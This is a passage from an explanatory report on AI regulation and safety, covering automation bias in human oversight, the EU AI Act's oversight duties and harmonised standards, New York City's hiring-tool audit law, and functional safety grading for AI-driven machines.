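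The operator nominally had everything on the list. She could see the road and had a steering wheel, a brake and the authority to use them. The NTSB ruled out her experience, her knowledge of the system, fatigue and impairment as factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The vehicle had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, but she was not paying attention. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works.

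Uber had also made the operator the final safeguard. Its system would not brake to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB also recommended that the federal road safety agency check whether companies' test plans include adequate monitoring of operators' engagement.

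### What oversight policies assume

A single crash cannot show whether human oversight works, because nobody counts the accidents that alert supervisors prevent. Governments still rely heavily on such oversight. In November 2026, the EU's scientific and ethics advisers called for stronger human oversight of AI uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*).

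The argument that human oversight makes a system acceptably safe goes as follows. A rule puts a person with the power to intervene in charge of the system. That person notices when the system is wrong and overrides it in those cases only. The person and the system together therefore do less harm than the system would alone, and the remaining harm is tolerable.

The first step is the easiest to achieve, at least in form. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid this restriction by having an official approve every decision. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but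 they suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information.

Green thinks such policies can do harm because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system all blamed the investigators, even though the chief and the companies had chosen to put the system into use. Green's review covers government, where many of the algorithms score people for risk, but the point about blame would apply equally to a supervisor who has 17 seconds per plan.

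### Noticing that the system is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss a problem that the system failed to flag.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered the accuracy of its advice in four steps, to 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, a large effect (partial eta squared of 0.30). Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the system had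 got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did.

In the last block all the advice was wrong, so the participants' 58% accuracy means that they rejected it more often than not. But half of them had classified each sound before seeing the advice, and their unaided accuracy did not fall over the experiment, so the bad advice made participants less accurate than they would have been alone. Having people answer before they see the advice is a well-known remedy that Green had considered promising. It did not help here, and in the last block the participants who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the others.

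The experiment has limits. The system always declined in the same order, and in the last block the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the pictures. Participants had no patient in front of them. In practice, faults could be subtler and doctors are busier.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

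Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy with the general public. The two groups followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% and 3.9% of cases. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that the AI fails to flag, which is closer to what happened in Tempe. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all had experts doing realistic tasks from their own work, whereas many of the others used online workers with little reason to care about the answer.

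Motivation and effort seem to matter a great deal in human oversight. In a randomised experiment described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work. If a warehouse operator lets a supervisor approve a plan with one click but requires a form to reject it, the operator is encouraging approvals. Time pressure is a less certain cause. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, reports that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

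### Overriding the right outputs

Overseers can do as much damage by distrusting a system as by trusting it too much. Green cites evidence that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode a system's recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention.

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* shows the same problem in medicine. Five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases. The AI system flagged every severe case, but using it reduced the misdiagnosis rate only slightly. Most of the errors involved one hard-to-recognise form of the disease, and they persisted despite the AI's flags.

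Good and bad influence can also occur in the same experiment. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors made 800 classifications of deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports. With an AI model's help, their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21. But 33 classifications that were right without AI became wrong with it, mostly where the report was ambiguous. The help was probably worthwhile, but a hospital that counted only the corrected errors would overestimate its value.

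Many policies call for explanations so that overseers can tell good outputs from bad. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. More recent evidence on AI assistance in general is more favorable to explanations, but it does not show that they help people catch dangerous errors.

### Are people and AI safer together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

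The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one experiment, AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. These results are awkward for oversight, because organisations tend to adopt AI for tasks where it outperforms their staff.

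Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of results that also measured AI alone, combinations again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for this update, and the researchers made only small checks, so individual figures may contain errors. The agreement with the earlier analysis still makes the overall pattern more credible.

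Oversight may still be useful for safety despite these averages, which usually count every error equally. A supervisor who delays ten good routes but prevents one crushed foot has done the job well, even though average performance falls. The experiments also involve people who work on every case, not people who wait months for a rare emergency. Still, the evidence shows that adding a person does not always make a system better.

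Even if human oversight reduces harm, the remaining harm may still be too great, as it can be when a large risk is halved. The last step of the argument therefore requires figures for how often the system goes wrong and how many of those errors the overseer stops.

### How Article 14 and the OCC word the duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording. The OCC's November 2026 framework for US bank examiners takes a looser approach. It creates no enforceable requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

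| | Article 14 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk systems in many sectors | Banks' everyday use of AI |
| Typical verb | "Shall" | "May" or "could" |
| How much oversight | In proportion to risk, autonomy and context | Can vary with consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume, among other factors |
| Power to intervene | People can override the system, or halt it in a safe state | A person on the loop has authority and a practical ability to intervene |

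Both are largely independent of technique. The OCC notes that a simple program with permission to make payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. But it aims the framework mainly at generative and agentic AI, and refers examiners to separate guidance for other models.

Article 14 is more specific about people, requiring the company that supplies a system to enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person independently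 misses 30% of false matches, the pair will miss 9%, but if both defer to the machine in the same way, that figure could be nearly 30%.

Neither text sets a level of performance. The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework and states that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". The statement does not include how many errors that person found.

### Measuring the supervisor's performance

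In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. The Tempe operator had working controls and knew the system, so an auditor using such a list might have found little wrong. Alternatively, the auditor can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct errors. This costs more, requires people who can run experiments, and may have to be repeated when the system or the staff change.

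For the warehouse robot, the operator could turn "effective oversight" into this requirement (all figures are invented):

> In 60 unannounced tests spread over ordinary shifts, supervisors must reject at least 54 dangerous plans before the robot sets off. They must also approve at least 98% of the safe plans they review.

The integrator would slip dangerous plans into the approval queue and program the motion controller to refuse any that a supervisor approved. The requirement's second sentence prevents supervisors from passing by rejecting everything. The operator can choose the screens, the staffing and the kind of explanation the planner gives. A design-specific rule might instead require the supervisor to press a button every 30 seconds. An inspector could check that in minutes, but the button presses would show only that the supervisor was awake.

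With 17 seconds per plan, the supervisors would almost certainly fail. The operator could send them only the plans that cross aisles where people work. If those are a fifth of the total, the supervisors would have about 86 seconds for each.

Suppose they then catch exactly 54 of the 60, or 90%. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 80% to 95%. If the planner produces one dangerous plan every two days, the number that gets past the supervisors is

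> 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 a day

or one every 20 days. At the lower end of the interval, it would be one every ten days. Few operators would accept either, so the supervisors can't be the only safeguard, and the motion controller has to block most of the remaining dangerous plans. It also has to work from different information, because an outdated map could mislead the supervisor and the controller alike.

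The tests can overstate the supervisors' performance. With three shifts a day and one test per shift, the supervisors would see 60 planted faults in 20 days and only about ten real ones. People who expect a fault every shift look harder, so the 90% rate would probably not last if the tests stopped. The operator should therefore keep running them to keep supervisors alert. Some tests should imitate a planner that slowly gets worse, because few of the doctors noticed that kind of failure.

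Planted faults measure only mistakes. To guard against misuse, the operator could require that nobody who can send a robot off its normal routes can also delete the record of it. For workers on the warehouse floor, it could require that anyone who reports a near miss gets an answer within a day.

If the supervisors catch only 30 of the 60, the operator might retrain them and keep using the planner. Green proposes a stricter rule for government, under which an agency would have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The operator could apply the evidence requirement by keeping the planner out of service until the supervisors pass the tests.

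## Regulatory risk and the route from law to standards

The warehouse operator invented its own test for supervisors because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no threshold for adequate oversight. Until someone turns general duties like this one into requirements an inspector can check, companies and the public face different kinds of regulatory risk.

For a company, regulatory risk is the chance of breaking rules that differ from place to place or change over time. A robot maker that sells in Germany, Texas and Japan has to follow three sets of rules, and it may spend a year preparing for a deadline that a legislature then moves. For the public, regulatory risk is the chance that the rules fail to prevent harm. The law may cover the wrong systems, a standard may require an uninformative test, or both may go unenforced.

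Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. When a legislature postpones a safety duty by a year, companies are less likely to break the law that year, but the people it would protect have to wait. A short official checklist that omits an important hazard can have a similar effect, because a company can complete it, stop worrying about the regulator and still hurt someone.

### From essential requirement to presumption of conformity

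Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements", which are general duties, and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for loans. Its essential requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 and cover subjects including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

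The European Commission described the route from law to standard in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act, it works like this:

1. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt the essential requirements.
2. The Commission asks recognised standards bodies to write standards that support them. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
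3. A joint committee of the two, called JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join through their national bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they do not draft.
4. CEN and CENELEC open each draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and against its own request.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Only then does the standard have legal effect.
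7. A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can follow the standard and gain a presumption of conformity.

Even after the Commission cites a standard, a national government or the European Parliament can object that the standard falls short. The Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Suppose an inspector doubts the accuracy of a hiring tool. If the vendor followed a cited standard on accuracy, the inspector has to show that the tool still breaks the law. Otherwise, the vendor has to show that its own method satisfies the Act. The presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers, according to the Commission's request to the standards bodies.

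Harmonised standards are voluntary because a provider may prove compliance another way, but the alternative can be expensive. Under Article 43 of the Act, a company that sells biometric identification systems may assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. Providers of hiring and credit tools assess themselves in either case, but without a standard they must make a case for compliance that no authority has yet accepted. A small company therefore has good reason to buy the standard.

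Splitting the rules into two layers lets the general duty last for decades while a committee revises the detail. New Zealand's building code had the same structure and failed where the lower layer had too little detail. The Commission's reviewers use a checklist that should reduce this risk, as it calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that other people can reproduce. About a dozen officials used it in February 2025 to review all the draft AI standards, and the level of technical detail was one of the main problems they found.

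### EN 18286, the first to arrive

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the route. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, and it supports Article 17 of the Act. Article 17 lists 13 elements that a quality management system must contain, including test procedures, data management, incident reporting and a division of responsibilities.

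CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by July 2026, but it had no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cited it in October. The citation took effect on 14 October, according to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

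Many companies would have preferred to use ISO/IEC 42001, which already existed. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard and the Act differ in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company can judge against its own objectives. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruiter's software wrongly rejects older applicants and nobody notices, the applicants lose jobs but the recruiter may lose very little. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess effects on people, but each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. A crosswalk that matched the two documents heading by heading could easily hide this difference.

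The citation lets a provider that follows EN 18286 in full presume that its management system satisfies Article 17. The presumption does not cover the accuracy of its hiring tool or the suitability of its training data, because the standards on those subjects are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything" is therefore premature.

EN 18286 also fits awkwardly into a procedure that the EU designed for products. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard's requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A quality management standard seems unable to meet that condition literally. The problem stems more from the decision to regulate companies' management through a system for regulating goods than from the standard itself.

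### Duties without standards

The other standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines. In autumn 2025 the standards bodies tried to catch up, partly by letting JTC 21 publish a draft without a final formal vote if the public enquiry vote was favourable. This was reported in the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee's work.

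| Date | What happened, or is due to happen |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After the first deadline passes, the Commission extends it to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | With that deadline also missed, the standards bodies allow the shorter procedure |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |
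| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The listed uses were due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 gave their providers another 16 months. In the recitals, the European Union blames the delay partly on missing standards and partly on national governments that had not set up their supervisory authorities.

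Providers could have complied without the missing standards, since the essential requirements were complete in 2024 and any provider could have prepared its own proof of compliance. Lawmakers evidently concluded that too few could do so at a reasonable cost. This is a serious problem for outcome-based rules, because the freedom to choose a method helps little if a company cannot tell when it has done enough. The delay is imperfect evidence of this problem, though, because the law would have been hard to enforce without working authorities even if every standard had been ready, and many companies had also lobbied for a delay.

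The Commission first proposed that the duties should begin only when standards and other help were available, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest, as ETUC explained in its December 2025 issue. This would have given a standards committee, some of whose members work for companies that the law will bind, some control over when the law took effect. The final version has fixed dates, which removes that influence and lets companies plan. But if JTC 21 has still not finished the standards by December 2027, providers will have to prove compliance in their own way or lawmakers will have to postpone the duties again.

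The European Commission could fill the gap itself by adopting "common specifications", which give the same presumption without needing a standards body. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to write any but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was more willing to issue guidance, which can help a careful provider but does not shift the burden of proof.

Standards for general-purpose models are further behind, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Developers can rely on the voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance, but the European Union confirms in its amendment that such codes give no presumption of conformity.

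The amendment also clarifies an exemption that could outlast the delay. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling identical units that don't comply until it significantly changes the design. Such exemptions are familiar for machines that factories make in the same form for years. For software, the exemption gives vendors a reason to release a product early and then avoid major improvements, including improvements to safety. Most AI products change often, so many vendors will soon lose the exemption unless they can persuade the authorities that none of their updates was significant.

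### Do private committees make the law?

In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that standards bodies would do the real rule-making. Their objection has gained force because the standards now determine when and how companies prepare.

The argument begins with the legal status of harmonised standards, which private organisations write but which form part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016. A job applicant cannot vote for the experts on the committee or find out whom they work for. This might be tolerable if the experts only decided technical questions such as how thick a cable should be, but an AI standard may also have to set how far a hiring tool's error rates can differ between men and women. Statisticians can measure that difference, but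 their training does not qualify them to judge how much of it is fair. If the committee sets the limit, a private body decides a question about people's rights that a legislature should decide.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *Bias baked in* (2025) that Microsoft, Google, Huawei and other technology companies are deeply involved in the standard-setting process and outnumber independent experts. The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the committee's minutes public.

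The European Commission replied that it controls the process throughout. It writes the request, has seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21, and can refuse to cite the resulting standards. It considers industry's role reasonable, since companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. A questionnaire in March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The EU also pays for some of this participation. The consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for standards work across all subjects, and ETUC receives €366,000. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the campaigners that far more fundamental-rights specialists were taking part than is usual for product rules.

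The reply is convincing about the Commission's power to reject standards, which it used on ISO/IEC 42001, but much less convincing about who takes part in drafting them. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics on participation, and the committee's online platform names only the national body that nominated each expert. An "independent" expert in the questionnaire could be a consultant with undisclosed corporate clients. Counting participants also misses the work between meetings, where a company that can pay an engineer to draft full-time has an advantage over a charity with one part-time volunteer.

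The two sides also disagree about when the public may see standards and the documents behind them. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they are part of the law. The Commission reads this as applying only after a standard is cited. Before then, it argues, drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the court took no position on documents about the drafting process. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public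 enquiry, but they cannot see who argued for which wording.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her office highlighted that request two days later in the title of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

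An ombudsman judges how officials apply the law, so the decision leaves open whether lawmakers should have delegated these questions. The case for delegating most technical matters is good, because a parliament has no special ability to specify things like the format of a log file. For questions of fairness, lawmakers could set the acceptable difference themselves and ask the committee only how to measure it. The AI Act does neither. If the committee also declines to set the difference, nobody can accuse it of making law, but the company that sells the hiring tool then makes the choice.

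### Voluntary frameworks and government tests

Other countries divide the work differently. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare official documents from seven countries and the EU as they stood in August 2026. The table draws partly on their account and adds a proposal from Microsoft:

| Approach | Source of the general duty | Who supplies the detail | What happens to a company that ignores the detail |
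|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act | Standards bodies, subject to the Commission's approval | It must prove compliance another way |
| US federal government | Existing laws, mostly sector by sector | NIST and sectoral agencies | Often nothing, unless an existing law or a contract applies |
| US states and cities | Laws on particular uses of AI | The law itself, or a local agency | It may have to pay a fine |
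| UK | Existing laws | The regulator for each sector | It depends on the regulator's powers |
| Japan | A 2025 law on promoting AI | Government guidance | The government can ask for information and publicise the case, but the law has no penalties for companies |
| Microsoft's proposal | A new law on the most advanced models | Government testers, building on industry practice | It could not release the model |

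Prabhakar and colleagues note that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute and still carry no penalty for noncompliance. They compare what governments have written but don't measure how well any of it works.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so much depends on the president. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety and replaced it with one on American leadership and removing barriers to development. Federal expectations changed within days, so companies faced regulatory risk in the first sense even though few rules were binding. State laws last longer but differ. For example, California makes large developers publish safety frameworks, while a company that only sells hiring software has to watch for laws on employment decisions wherever its customers recruit.

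The UK relies on existing regulators. This has advantages for the warehouse, because British employers must already reduce risks to their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, whether a robot's planner is an AI model or a timetable. It works less well for harms that cross sectors or that no existing law describes. The first gap the House of Commons committee listed in *Guardrails for growth* is the definition of harms and acceptable risks. This gap is in the upper layer, and a regulator can hardly write a good test for a harm that Parliament has not defined.

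Direct government testing would bypass much of the standards process. Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own evaluations and checks by independent experts. Microsoft argues that these models may have new abilities that outsiders do not yet understand, and that governments have sensitive data and expertise that a good test might need.

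A public tester is accountable to voters, at least indirectly, and can keep its questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. But Microsoft also wants governments to build on industry's standards and involve industry experts from the start, so the dispute over who writes the rules would partly return. Microsoft would have to submit its own models, which makes the proposal more credible, but it could also bear the delay and expense more easily than a small competitor. A larger limitation is that few systems would undergo such tests. Even if a government laboratory established that a model cannot help design a weapon, the same model could still rank job applicants unfairly once connected to an employer's records.

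### New York's hiring-tool audits

A law can define its test precisely and still have little effect if companies decide whether it applies to them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is a clear example in AI.

An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

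> impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Anybody with the data can repeat the calculation. It works for any kind of software, so the duty is largely independent of technique.

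The law's weakness is that it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool that produces a score is covered if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can conclude that it doesn't have to disclose anything to the public.

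*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested the result by having 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Some of the others may not have used such tools, some may have decided that their tools were out of scope, and some may have broken the law. An outsider cannot tell which, because the law requires no statement from an employer that considers itself exempt. The researchers call this "null compliance".

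They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using them or decided that the law did not apply to them. The study therefore cannot show how many employers broke the law, but it is strong evidence that a duty to disclose publicly produces little information when those subject to it decide whether it applies to them.

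A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that lax enforcement made matters worse. The city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints works poorly here because candidates who never learn that software screened them have no reason to complain.

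The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it belongs to a listed use such as hiring, must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. The EU shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept the duty to register. In New York, a similar rule would require every employer that uses screening software to publish either an audit or a signed explanation for not having one.

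### Who must answer for the robot's planner

The integrator has a similar choice about the warehouse robot, but the EU's database does not cover that choice because it applies to listed uses, not to components of machines. Under the amended Act, an AI component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the recitals, software that serves only automation or efficiency has no safety function. The integrator might therefore argue that its planner is not a safety component because it only schedules deliveries.

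Whether the argument holds depends on the rest of the robot. If the motion controller obeys any route it receives, a faulty plan can injure someone, and the planner is a safety component whatever the brochure calls it. If the controller rejects every dangerous move, the integrator has a much better case. The operator could settle the matter by putting this requirement in the purchase contract (the time limits are invented):

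> Before delivery, the integrator must list every AI component and state whether it is a safety component. For each component it classifies as not a safety component, the integrator must supply test results showing that the component's failure cannot endanger anyone. It must repeat the tests within ten days of any change to the component or to the controls around it. It must give the regulator the documents within five days of a request.

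This deals with the original confusion, in which the developer and the integrator each thought the other had to assess the planner. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI require the developer to give the integrator information about the model. The integrator has to assess the planner as part of the robot, because only the integrator knows what the motion controller will block. The detailed duties for AI in machines will come through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, but the operator can ask for the list now.

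## Physical AI and machine safety

Physical AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot or an automated vehicle. Users can often ignore a chatbot's bad answer, and the developer can correct the model before the next person asks. A robot's bad decision can crush someone's foot within a second, and updating the software afterwards can't undo the injury. Ono points out in *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI* that physical operations rarely allow the rollback that digital services rely on, and that a new model can change a machine's paths and safety margins.

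In *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World*, Neely (2026) calls for rules for AI in machines before such machines become normal. Many rules already exist, because engineers have been protecting people from moving machinery for more than a century. TC260 lists a model's false outputs, errors in recognising objects, flawed control algorithms and broken hardware among the reasons a robot might hurt someone. Engineers have mature methods for handling broken hardware, but much weaker ones for a model that works as built and still produces a dangerous action.

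### Four terms from machine safety

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines the first two of these terms. The third comes from functional safety standards and the fourth from automated driving.

- A **hazard** is "a potential source of injury or damage to health". A crate on a raised arm is a hazard even if it never falls.
- A **safety function** carries out a protective measure, so its failure could increase a risk. Stopping the robot when somebody is close is a safety function, whereas delivering the crate on time is not.
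- **Functional safety** is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. A fence protects people without any control system, but a scanner that stops the wheels has to work at the right moment.
- An **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which an automated system should work. For the warehouse robot, it might be a dry, level floor, indoor lighting and no children.

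### How ISO 13849 grades a safety function

ISO 13849 is the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems. It grades each safety function by how often it is expected to fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, as when a scanner stops detecting people without reporting a fault.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, in continuous use |
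|---|---|---|
| a | At least 10^-5 and below 10^-4 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | At least 3 × 10^-6 and below 10^-5 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | At least 10^-6 and below 3 × 10^-6 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | At least 10^-7 and below 10^-6 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | At least 10^-8 and below 10^-7 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The designer first determines which level the function needs from how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. The warehouse robot could cause a permanent injury, and people share its aisles all day. The standard's risk graph therefore gives level d if they can usually step aside and level e if they can't.

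To calculate what the hardware can achieve, the designer then considers the failure rates of components, the share of faults the system detects itself, whether a second channel can take over from a broken one, and the chance that a single cause, such as overheating, disables both channels. In an invented example, the scanner contributes 10^-7 dangerous failures an hour, the safety controller 0.5 × 10^-7 and the brakes 3 × 10^-7. The total is 4.5 × 10^-7, which is within level d, provided that each part also meets the standard's other requirements for that level.

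Fifty robots running continuously would accumulate 438,000 hours a year, so the operator should expect about one dangerous failure every five years. Injuries should be less frequent, because a failure can injure someone only if they are in the robot's path after its safety function fails and before anyone notices.

### Why a planner has no such number

The calculation works because hardware wears out at rates that manufacturers can measure on thousands of identical parts. Software doesn't wear out, but if it contains a fault, it fails whenever the conditions that trigger the fault arise. ISO 13849 therefore addresses software mainly by setting requirements for how engineers develop it. They write a specification, build the program to match it, review the code and test it.

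A learned planner fits this process badly. Nobody wrote a specification for each of its decisions, and a reviewer can't read billions of weights like lines of code. Its failures per hour also depend on the warehouse. A planner that fails whenever two orders conflict could be nearly faultless in a quiet warehouse and dangerous in a busy one.

The integrator could try to measure how often the planner produces a dangerous plan. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^-6 an hour would take about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous plan, according to the zero-failure bound. A hundred robots running continuously would need 3.4 years, and the count would restart with each new planner. A narrow learned function, such as recognising one shape under fixed lighting, might be easier to assess, but a general-purpose planner that accepts orders in ordinary language is close to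 the hardest case.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing functional safety standards. For the second, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods of achieving them. For the third, they do not yet have such methods. The report also separates AI that carries out a safety function from AI that does not. ISO and IEC have been developing a three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this analysis into requirements.

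### 275 million miles

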